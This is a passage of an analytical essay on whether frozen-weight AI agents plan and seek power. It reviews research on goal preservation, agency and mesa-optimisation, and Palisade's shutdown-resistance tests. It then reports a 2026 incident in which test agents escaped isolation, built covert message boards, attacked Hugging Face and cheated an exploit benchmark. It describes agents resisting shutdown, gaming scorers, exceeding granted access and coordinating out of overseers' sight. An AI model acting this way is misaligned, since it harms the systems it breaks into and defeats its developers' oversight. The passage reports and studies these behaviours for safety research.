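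Southan and colleagues consider what they call the delay objection, which is that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it now wouldn't be. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack the means to one's end, but make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian gives up the goal, her failure to paint the wall comes afterwards, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

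The critic replies, in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, that the exception rests on confusing failure to achieve a goal with failure to take the necessary means to it. Only the second is means-irrational, and Marian fails in this way on the first day, because keeping the goal is one of the necessary means. This seems right if having a goal includes caring whether it is ever achieved. Another commenter thinks it does, and that a goal without any such desire is hardly a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and thinks some agents may pursue an end without caring about it as humans do.

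Much of the discussion is about how an agent should evaluate a future in which its goals are different. Suppose a blue wall is worth 1 to Marian. Suppose also that without the button, she will wake up wanting only to sit still. She can easily do that, and it will then be worth 1 to her.

| How Marian evaluates her options | Press the button | Don't press it |
|---|---|---|
| by today's goal | 1 | 0 |
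| by the goal she will have tomorrow | 1 | 1 |
| by how often she fails at a goal while she has it | 0 failures | 0 failures |

Under the first rule, she presses the button. One commenter cites Everitt and colleagues, who concluded in their work on self-modifying agents that an agent resists changes to its goal if it uses its current goal to evaluate the future. Under the second rule, she is indifferent, but she would prefer the change if there were any risk of failing to finish the wall. A commenter points out that an agent following this rule would want to replace its goals with very easy ones. Southan says his argument doesn't depend on that rule, because giving up a goal doesn't have to satisfy anything. The position he defends is closest to the third rule.

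Southan also says that the conclusion is narrower than many readers assumed. Keeping a goal can be rational, because it usually makes an agent more likely to achieve that goal, but giving it up isn't irrational. He doesn't predict that AI systems will change their goals, and he accepts that they might protect them for other reasons. One commenter argues that developers are likely to build systems that follow the first rule, because humans roughly follow it and current systems seem to follow it a little. Southan finds this plausible, but notes that it concerns particular kinds of AI, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover any rational agent.

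The philosopher Gallow, who uses decision theory to examine instrumental convergence, also reaches a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. He supposes that an agent's intrinsic desires are chosen at random. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable*, he finds that instrumental rationality then biases the agent towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave it more options later, but doesn't guarantee that it will do either.

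How an agent responds when its developers want to retrain it depends more on which rule, if any, it applies than on which rule is rational. PlaNet scores future states with its current reward model. If its predictions covered its own retraining, it would score the results with that same model, as under the first rule, and might avoid a change that scored badly. The agent with the two-entry table applies no rule to its future. It would resist retraining only if the process that selected its table had produced an entry with that effect.

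## What it takes for a fixed agent to seek something

An agent can resist retraining because of an entry in a lookup table or because of a plan it works out while running. An observer who sees only the resistance can't tell which caused it. Whether the agent was seeking anything depends on what about it is fixed and on what seeking requires.

### What can still vary

An agent that keeps learning still has a constant learning algorithm, while an agent that repeats a fixed list of actions can end up in different places if the environment changes. These are the extremes of five cases:

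| Agent | What stays constant | What can vary during execution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | the sequence of actions | only where the actions lead |
| Fixed table | the action for each state | which states, and so which actions, come up |
| Frozen weights with memory or context | the weights | the action in a given state, which can depend on earlier events or on a prompt |
| Fixed goal with run-time planning | the goal and the planning procedure | the plan, which depends on what the agent predicts |
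| Continued learning | the learning algorithm | the table or the weights themselves |

The cases can overlap. For example, PlaNet plans with frozen weights. Memory can also look like learning. Suppose a frozen network pushes a locked door and its memory records the failure. With that memory as input, the same weights may produce a different action next time. If someone wipes the memory, the agent goes back to pushing the door, whereas an agent that had learned from the failure by updating its weights would not.

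### Four criteria for seeking power

The claim that an agent seeks power can mean at least four things. The weakest is that its action leads to more power than an alternative would. Turner and colleagues' formal definition requires only this, so an agent that follows a fixed list of actions beginning with "go right" can meet it.

A stronger reading is that a person or process selected the behaviour because it gained power. The original programmer's choice doesn't quite qualify, because she sent the agent through the hall to reach B and would have done the same if the hall had had no door to C. Now suppose she knows only that A has reward 0.6, that one of B and C has reward 1 and the other 0, with equal chances, and that a sign in the hall will show the agent which has reward 1. Going right and following the sign earns 1 in the long run if both doors work, but only 0.5 on average if just one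 works, which is less than A offers. So she installs a table that goes right and follows the sign, this time because the hall offers a choice.

The remaining two criteria concern the system itself. One is that it would act otherwise if its actions had other effects. The other, which is the most demanding, is that it represents power as a means to something and acts on that representation. Applied to the five cases, the criteria give these results:

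| Agent | Action leads to more power | Behaviour selected because it gained power | Would act otherwise if its actions had other effects | Represents power as a means and acts on that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | possible | possible | no | no |
| Fixed table | possible | possible | only if the change appears in the state and the table has an entry for it | no |
| Frozen weights with memory or context | possible | possible | if the input reveals the change and the weights respond to it | possible |
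| Fixed goal with run-time planning | possible | possible | if the agent's model registers the change | if the model covers power |
| Continued learning | possible | possible, including during use | usually, after enough experience | possible, but not necessary |

Any of these agents can take an action that leads to more power, and a designer or training process could have selected any of them for doing so. The first two columns therefore don't distinguish the cases.

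### A table and a planner at a locked door

In this example, the rewards are the original 0.6 for A, 1 for B and 0.2 for C, with γ = 0.9, and a service passage also leads from the start to the hall. One agent follows a table: from the start, go right; from the passage, go on to the hall; from the hall, enter B. The other is a planner with no such entries. Like PlaNet, it compares its options at each step. From the start, it calculates values of 8.1 for going right, 7.29 for taking the passage, which is one step longer, and 5.4 for going left.

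Both agents go right and enter B on every run, so the theorems can't tell them apart.

After deployment, someone locks the door between the start and the hall, so pushing it no longer moves the agent. If the planner's model registers the lock, the planner compares 7.29 for the passage with 5.4 for going left to A, and takes the passage. The agent with the table keeps pushing the door forever. If the passage had three rooms instead of one, it would be worth 5.90 and the planner would still take it. With four rooms it would be worth 5.31, so the planner would go left to A. The planner's route therefore depends both on what lies beyond the door and on how hard it is to get there.

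The programmer could have prepared the table for this by making "at the start with the door locked" a separate state, with an entry that sends the agent to the passage. The agent would then pass the same test. But she would have to foresee each case. Ten doors that may or may not be locked give 1,024 combinations for every place the agent can be, and forty give more than a trillion. The planner handles all of them with one procedure, provided its model covers them.

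That proviso can fail if the planner's model is frozen and comes from a building where every door was open, because the model may have no way to represent a lock. The planner then predicts that pushing the door leads to the hall, ends up back at the start, and repeats the prediction and the push. It behaves as the table does, even though it represents the hall as a step towards B and acts on that.

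A learner, by contrast, can adapt to a change without representing it. For example, the policy with a single weight w is more likely to go right when w is higher. If going right is no longer rewarded and going left is, each rewarded trip to the left lowers w, until the agent goes left almost every time. It has adapted to the lock, but nothing in it represents the lock, the hall or B.

### Adaptation that happened before deployment

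*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any device could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so the paper concludes that the rock isn't an agent.

The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of an icy path with three squares and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, the two results swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change will choose left.

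The definition includes how the mouse becomes aware of such a change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the path again and again. It has a chance to learn and adapt if the change applies in every trial, but not if the change is made in a single trial after it has finished learning. They compare this to a game in which a player who learns of a new rule before choosing a policy can take it into account, while a player who has already committed to a policy has to follow it even if it no longer makes sense.

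Kenton and colleagues argue that a system that adapted only while it was being made is generally not an agent by itself, but that the system together with the process that created it can be. Their example is a thermostat whose heater is changed so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its creation process together are an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process counts as an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the learned policy "in general" does not, because it is frozen. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

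By this standard, the programmer and her table together form an agent that goes right for the sake of B, but the table alone does not. The adaptation, like the optimisation, therefore happens before deployment.

The words "in general" allow exceptions, and the planner that takes the passage looks like one. But whether it has adapted its policy depends on how we model the situation. If we treat the lock as something the planner observes, its rule for turning observations into actions stays the same and only its action changes. If we treat the lock as part of how the environment responds to actions, and the planner's current information as part of its policy, then the policy changes too. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of relativity, since in their framework whether something counts as a decision depends on which other variables the modeller includes. Under both descriptions, the planner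 takes the passage because of the lock, so the choice between them affects whether we call it an agent but not what we expect it to do.

Where the agent's boundary is drawn also matters within a single AI system. In a common design called actor-critic, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action the critic rates highest. The actor responds only to the critic, whose only objective is to make accurate estimates. Kenton and colleagues consider it a mistake to model the critic as the sole agent and conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings. They find that incentive when they treat the two components as one agent.

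### Telling a means from a side effect

An agent that adapts so that it always reaches the hall might value the hall for itself, or only because of B. Kenton and colleagues have a test for this. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. The same test works on the planner. Suppose we wall up both doors inside the hall and then change which route leads there. A planner that wants only B will ignore the change and go left. An agent that still takes whichever route leads to the hall values the hall for itself.

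*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have burned down the garage even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. A robot that resists being switched off because it is fetching coffee intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist if it were certain to stay on anyway.

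An awkward consequence of the definition is that a planner that knows exactly what it wants may take the power-seeking action without intending to gain the extra options. The planner that goes right intends to gain access to B, because going left would be just as good in the long run if it also gave access to B. If going left gave access to C instead, the best on that side would still be 0.6, compared with 1 on the right. The door to C is therefore a side effect, like Alice's car, even though this second door is what gives the hall more POWER than A when all states have independent rewards from the same distribution.

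This changes when the planner doesn't yet know whether B or C is better and has to read the sign to find out. With the sign and access to B alone, going left would rise in value to 0.8, since the agent could choose B half the time and settle for A otherwise. Going right is worth 1, and going left is worth as much only with access to both B and C, so the planner intends to have both. An agent that is uncertain about what it will need therefore has a reason to want options in general.

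For the agent with the table, it matters whose decision one examines. Ward and colleagues restrict their formal model to a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy, which in this case the programmer made. They also give a definition of intention based only on behaviour, which agrees with the first if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it would still do the best thing after the relevant changes. The agent with the table is not robustly optimal, as the locked door example shows.

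If an agent adapts well enough, changes in its choices can reveal what those choices take into account. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a simulation in which an experimenter can't observe two disease states but can intervene on them, for instance by curing one disease. The experimenter sees how a doctor's treatment policy changes, and from these changes alone can work out how likely each combination of diseases is and which disease causes which. The result is exact if the doctor always adapts perfectly, and the inferred causal structure remains mostly correct even when the doctor is allowed fairly large mistakes. However, the simulation calculates a new policy for the doctor in each environment. It supports a link between adapting and having a model of causes, but a frozen policy that never adapts gives the experimenter no changes to learn from.

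### The purpose of a system and the goal inside it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way to recognise agents without knowing how they work. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, an agent is something whose behaviour we can usefully understand as an attempt to achieve an objective. As long as the doors stay open, assuming "it wants to get to B" predicts the behaviour of the table and the planner equally well. After someone locks the door, that assumption predicts that both will take the passage, but only the planner does. A list of the table's entries predicts its behaviour better and is hardly any longer than the assumption.

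Orseau and colleagues formalised this approach in 2018 by measuring how much an objective compresses the description of a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that an objective can't shorten the description of a single left-or-right choice. They also point out that the measure depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal structure. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the designer did the searching. The paper therefore distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what it has been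 optimised to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for. Every AI system has a purpose, but it may not have a goal.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" considers training that produces a network that is itself an optimiser. It calls the training process the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser. The two can have different objectives, and after training only the network's own objective guides its search. The result can be goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun. In another example, a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might search for red things when placed in a maze with blue doors.

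They state that a table which learns the right output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimiser. Training might produce one, however, when the search is worth doing at run time. Their simple model lets the base optimiser spend an amount of optimisation P, measured in bits, on a network that will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Making the network capable of x bits of search costs f(x), and the rest of P goes into preparing answers in advance. Each situation then gets a total of

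(P − f(x))/N + x

because the prepared part has to cover all N situations, while the network can direct its whole search at the one it is in. To put numbers to this, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 50x, so that x can be at most 20. With 10 kinds of situation, preparing everything in advance gives 100 bits for each, and the maximum of run-time search gives only 20. With 200 kinds, preparation gives 5 and search still gives 20.

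Hubinger and colleagues add that a short search procedure can be simpler to encode than a long list of turns through a maze, but a penalty on running time would favour prepared answers. They call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and it shows at most when planning would be an advantage. Only experiments can establish whether training has produced planning in a particular network.

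### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out what a system needs before arguments about the usefulness of power apply to its behaviour. The system needs agentic planning, meaning it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also needs strategic awareness, meaning those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Its objective need not be an explicit function. Carlsmith doesn't require the system to learn during use or modify itself, so a fixed planner can qualify.

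The planner at the locked door has the first property but not the second, because its model covers only a few rooms. Carlsmith draws the same distinction for AlphaGo, which plans its moves in the board game Go but models only the board. Thermostats and bottle caps don't plan at all. A system that writes a good business plan on request doesn't meet the condition either, unless it produces the plan to promote an objective of its own.

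Unlike Hubinger and colleagues, Carlsmith doesn't require a particular kind of algorithm. He requires only that what the system does be close enough to planning for the same predictions to hold. This resembles the intentional stance, but the predictions have to cover what the system would do when circumstances change. His examples also show that it can be hard to tell whether a system meets this standard. In one, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for seeing their opponents or for staying out of sight. The agents learned to move blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because controlling these objects helped them win. Training selected behaviour that gained control of resources, but Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning to ascribe to the agents.

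In a later essay, Carlsmith breaks the conditions down further. The system must be able to plan, and its behaviour in the case at hand must result from planning, since a language model may be able to plan but still produce output that doesn't come from a plan. It must be consistent enough to carry the plan out, and it must consider seeking power among its options. As for motivation, it must care at least a little about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain the power and use it. If an agent has only ten minutes to finish a programming task, hacking into more computers may not be worthwhile. He thinks existing AI agents satisfy many of these conditions.

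Even then, an agent will seek power only if it prefers doing so to its other options. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. For Carlsmith, the choice depends on how good the best ordinary option is, how much the agent wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes a failed attempt. Suppose a planner rates its ordinary work at 5, the power at 10, the necessary deception at −3 and a failed attempt at −4. With an even chance of success, seeking power is worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.5, so it keeps working. If success were certain, seeking power would be worth 7, so the same frozen planner, with the same goals, would seek it.

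### Can a rule that never changes deliberate?

There is a serious argument that none of this counts as seeking if the agent is fixed. For every input the planner could receive, its makers have already determined the output, or at least its probability. In principle, someone could write all the inputs and outputs in one enormous table. An agent that looked up its actions in this table would behave exactly as the planner does, including taking the passage when the door is locked. If that agent doesn't seek anything, it is hard to see why the planner would. On this view, the real search took place before deployment, and the agent only carries out the result. *Discovering Agents* seems to agree in its verdict on thermostats and frozen policies.

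The argument is right about the agent with three entries, since the pursuit of B ended when the programmer finished her calculation.

If this argument showed that no fixed agent can seek anything, it would show the same of agents that keep learning. They also follow a constant rule, because their learning algorithm and whole history determine their next action, apart from chance. Someone could write out that rule as a table too, only a larger one. If human brains follow unchanging physical laws, the same is true of people. An objection to fixed agents has to explain why an agent can seek something if it stores experience in its weights, but not if it stores that experience in a memory or uses it in a calculation.

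Another mistake in the argument is to treat a determined result as already worked out. A calculator's circuits determine the answer to 4,817 × 362 before anyone presses a key, but the answer isn't stored in them, and the calculator still has to multiply. Similarly, the rule "compare where each route leads and take the best" can stay the same for years, but the agent makes the comparison at each step, and the result depends on which doors are open.

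The enormous table's entry for the locked door would be correct because the planner, or something equivalent, had compared routes to produce it. Nobody could complete such a table for a language model, since inputs of just 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. But the table would pass every behavioural test that the planner passes, so behaviour alone can't prove that a system represents power as a means. That is a reason to examine how a system produces its behaviour, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, but it doesn't show that the planner fails to plan.

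Because the planner is fixed, it can't revise the goal in its weights or allow for a kind of change that its model can't represent. If it ranks B highest today, it will do so on every later run. Each time someone closes one way into the hall, it will look for another, until reaching B is no longer worth the detour.

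## Evidence that networks with frozen weights plan and take power-relevant actions

The planner at the locked door compares routes because its programmer wrote a procedure for comparing them. Nobody writes such a procedure for a network that learns from rewards, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out whether it plans. The clearest results come from a small network that plays a puzzle game. Researchers know less about planning inside large language models, but they have more evidence about how these models behave, including actions that keep a system running or give it access that nobody granted.

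### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and then studied how it chose its moves. The network carries an internal state from one step to the next and updates it three times before each move, so it has a memory even after training, when its weights are frozen. Unlike PlaNet, it has no separate model that predicts what its moves will do.

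Guez and colleagues had found in 2019 that networks of this design play better when they get extra computation. If the network has to stand still for a few steps before its first move, it can benefit from the wait because its internal state keeps changing. A table that pairs each board with a move would gain nothing, since the board stays the same and so does the entry. But the network might be using the time for something other than planning, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans in its internal state.

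They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To find plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For every square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it again and from which side. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square. After training on 3,000 games, the probes did far better on 1,000 new ones than similar probes that were given only the board. The network's activity therefore contains information about future moves that a simple classifier can't get from the board alone.

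Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a gap or an error. Bush and colleagues found that these paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. On some boards, the network seemed to start with an obvious route and replace it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. The researchers also made the network stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra updates. Its plans became more accurate over these updates, although neither the board nor the weights changed.

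A probe can find information that a network never uses. To check that the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels that can be solved by a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short one. They changed its internal state by adding the numbers that the probes associate with "never" on the squares of the short route, and the numbers for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with numbers from random, untrained probes.

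| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

There were 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The random probes' results varied widely, and changing the box's route in the first layer worked only a little more than half the time. Even so, the trained probes did much better than the random ones in every layer, which is good evidence that the network acts on the plans the probes detect.

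The evidence that the network evaluates those plans is weaker because it comes mainly from individual boards where the network appears to change its plan for a good reason. The probes tested for future moves and pushes, not for an explicitly represented objective, so they don't show whether the network is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

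The network learned to plan during training, but it forms a plan for a particular board only when it sees that board. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The more accurately a copy's plans could be decoded with the probes, the more additional levels it solved when made to wait five steps before acting. This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many things about a network improve together during training, but it is consistent with them. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network planning in levels where walls appear and disappear during play. In those examples it resembles the planner that finds the passage when someone locks the door. The network represents steps towards a solved puzzle, but nothing in Sokoban corresponds to gaining power over anyone, so it has Carlsmith's agentic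 planning without his strategic awareness.

### Choosing a word before writing the line

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and could do so without planning ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, in cases including a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, candidate rhymes were already active in the model at the line break, and it wrote the second line to lead up to "rabbit".

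Researchers who later received funding through Manifund, a platform for research grants, objected that this evidence came from a single prompt. They set out to test the effect on a larger scale and in tasks other than poetry. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses simpler methods that work on many models. It steers a model by adding a chosen set of numbers to the model's activity while it runs, much as Bush and colleagues did. Steering can change which family of rhymes a model uses, such as words in "-ight", or which answer it gives to a question, such as "whale". The circuits involved resemble those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

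*What's the Plan?* calls this implicit planning, meaning that the model picks its next token to prepare for a later one. For example, a model that is going to write "elephant" must first write "an" instead of "a". This definition requires less than Bush and colleagues' does, because the model need not compare options or predict their outcomes. As in Sokoban, the weights stay the same, and the model settles on a word when it processes the prompt. Planning one line ahead falls far short of planning to obtain resources, which none of these experiments tested for.

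*What's the Plan?* also cites a finding by Turpin and colleagues that models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that rationalised it. To do so, a model must already have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasoning, which supports implicit planning. The finding is also a reason for caution about using a model's written reasoning as evidence of why it acted, and much of the evidence about larger models relies on such reasoning.

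### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down before finishing a task. Each model answered a series of simple questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it received a message that its next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. According to Thorstad, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions.

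*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes actively subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task, though the models differed greatly in how often they did this. Thorstad thinks most of the results for twelve of the thirteen might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. He accepts that the experiments suggest some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. He treats it as a separate question whether such evidence can support the claim that future systems would resist even if the result were an existential catastrophe.

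Palisade's original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, tested whether clearer instructions would reduce resistance. One version of the prompt asked the model to "please allow yourself to be shut down". The next used "must" instead, and the last added that this instruction took priority over all others. Clearer wording reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it in OpenAI's reasoning models.

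In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team then examined the same set-up. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was resisting shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting.

The Google DeepMind team's explanation is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't value its survival for its own sake, but it isn't evidence against instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a model to value survival in that way. A model that avoids shutdown because it has questions left to answer is doing roughly what Bostrom described. The title of Palisade's later paper also attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, so the two groups agree on more than their dispute suggests.

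Unclear instructions may not be the whole explanation either. Palisade found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If only the instruction's clarity mattered, moving it would make no difference. Placement may affect which of two instructions a model prioritises, but the result then depends on how training taught it to rank instructions, as well as on how clear they are.

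In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter suggested that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals, but doesn't find this reason strong enough to override an explicit instruction. In reply, another distinguished between narrow and general instrumental convergence. In the narrow case, the model avoids shutdown only while shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task it has been given. In the general case, training has made it inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The second commenter thought that instruction-following and narrow convergence could together be enough to explain the results.

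Narrow convergence arises during execution, because the prompt supplies the goal and a different prompt can remove the reason to resist. General convergence would be a disposition that training put into the weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to clarification fits narrow convergence better, since the same weights produced resistance with one prompt and compliance with another. But a general disposition that gives way to explicit instructions would produce the same pattern.

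The resisting models meet the weakest criterion for seeking power, because their actions kept them running when they would otherwise have stopped. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggests that it also meets the most demanding criterion, at least in a small way, because it treated continued operation as a means to finishing the task. Testing whether a model would act differently if its actions had different effects would require keeping the instructions the same and changing what shutdown does, for instance by having the message say that another copy would answer the remaining questions. A model that wanted only to get the questions answered would then have no reason to resist, while one that valued staying on for its own sake would still resist.

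### The attack on Hugging Face

Palisade's models acted in a small artificial setting. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. An agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a piece of hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

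OpenAI opened its records to two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents started with different tasks, but they were all runs of these two models and read one another's messages, so the 700 that joined are not independent examples of AI systems choosing to attack.

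### Whether the weights were fixed

The July attack happened during evaluations, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. An evaluation normally tests a model without updating it, so the weights were very probably fixed during the attack. The report also describes separate events in May, when agents in training runs began to leave notes for one another and to get around the limits on their internet access. In early August, before the report came out, Willison (2026) suspected that the attack had happened while OpenAI was still training the model, because a company presentation had mentioned a training run and a reward signal.

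The agents' behaviour nevertheless changed a lot over those few days. One agent found the shared message area too crowded and created a separate inbox for replies. Other agents later set up their own inboxes, at least one of them after looking at another agent's. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign important messages so that others could check who had sent them. Because the weights were fixed, these changes came from what the agents read and wrote, with the message board working as a memory shared by many copies of the same network.

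On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the system where earlier agents kept their messages, erasing them all. By the evening of 8 July, agents in new runs were communicating again, and the one that started the main message board didn't know that there had been others. If the practice had depended on memory alone, it would have been lost with the messages. Its quick return suggests that the tendency was in the weights and only the details were in the memory.

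### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But their reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They hoped to find details of this scorer at Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that this was the most common reason the agents gave for joining. Others joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

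In fact, OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. The attack therefore brought them no closer to passing, and it makes sense only as a response to the check they predicted. The agents wrote down this prediction and organised several days of work around it, which distinguishes it from a mistaken entry in a table.

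The agents' behaviour also depended on whether they could solve a task directly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. We would expect this if agents look for another route when they can't solve a task directly. But agents with unsolved tasks may also have worked for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to use the board.

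One of the main coordinating agents sent other agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to exploit. When they found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. An agent that sought access only as a means would behave this way, but the record ends soon afterwards, and METR notes that the agent may have run out of its computing budget. Another agent prepared to tamper with the scoring process, then removed what it had set up because it estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its own submission in more than 20%. It made this comparison, which is the kind Carlsmith describes, during the run.

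The agents therefore come closer than Palisade's models to the most demanding criterion. They gained new access, described it in their reasoning as useful for a further end, and acted on that reasoning. Their goal was only to pass a test, and METR found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But Bostrom's thesis applies even to modest goals, provided that more access would help to achieve them.

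### What training had already rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating became more common as they progressed. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems also increased over one of these runs. If access to forbidden systems counts as power, this meets the criterion that selection favoured the behaviour because it gained power, since the access led to the reward.

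OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels instead, and rewards reinforced this too. Over one run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

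It is hard to say how much the July agents worked out for themselves. In May, agents in training runs had already searched Hugging Face for missing files and used credentials that other people had left exposed. The July agents had to discover new weaknesses, divide up the work and respond to events that no training run could have contained. But training had already rewarded their general approach of looking outside the permitted area when a task seemed impossible.

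Several agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only the others, which doesn't fit the picture of an agent pursuing its own score. One described this in its reasoning as altruistic. The collaboration training OpenAI describes may explain this behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew of other models in the scenario. The researchers suggest that models may be reproducing a protective instinct found in human writing. Under either explanation, the behaviour would come from training and not from a calculation about the agent's own task.

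### How far the records can be trusted

METR's account of the motive relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may omit the real causes of their behaviour or rationalise it, as Turpin and colleagues' experiments show. However, the agents wrote openly about cheating, which makes it less likely that they were trying to look good. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

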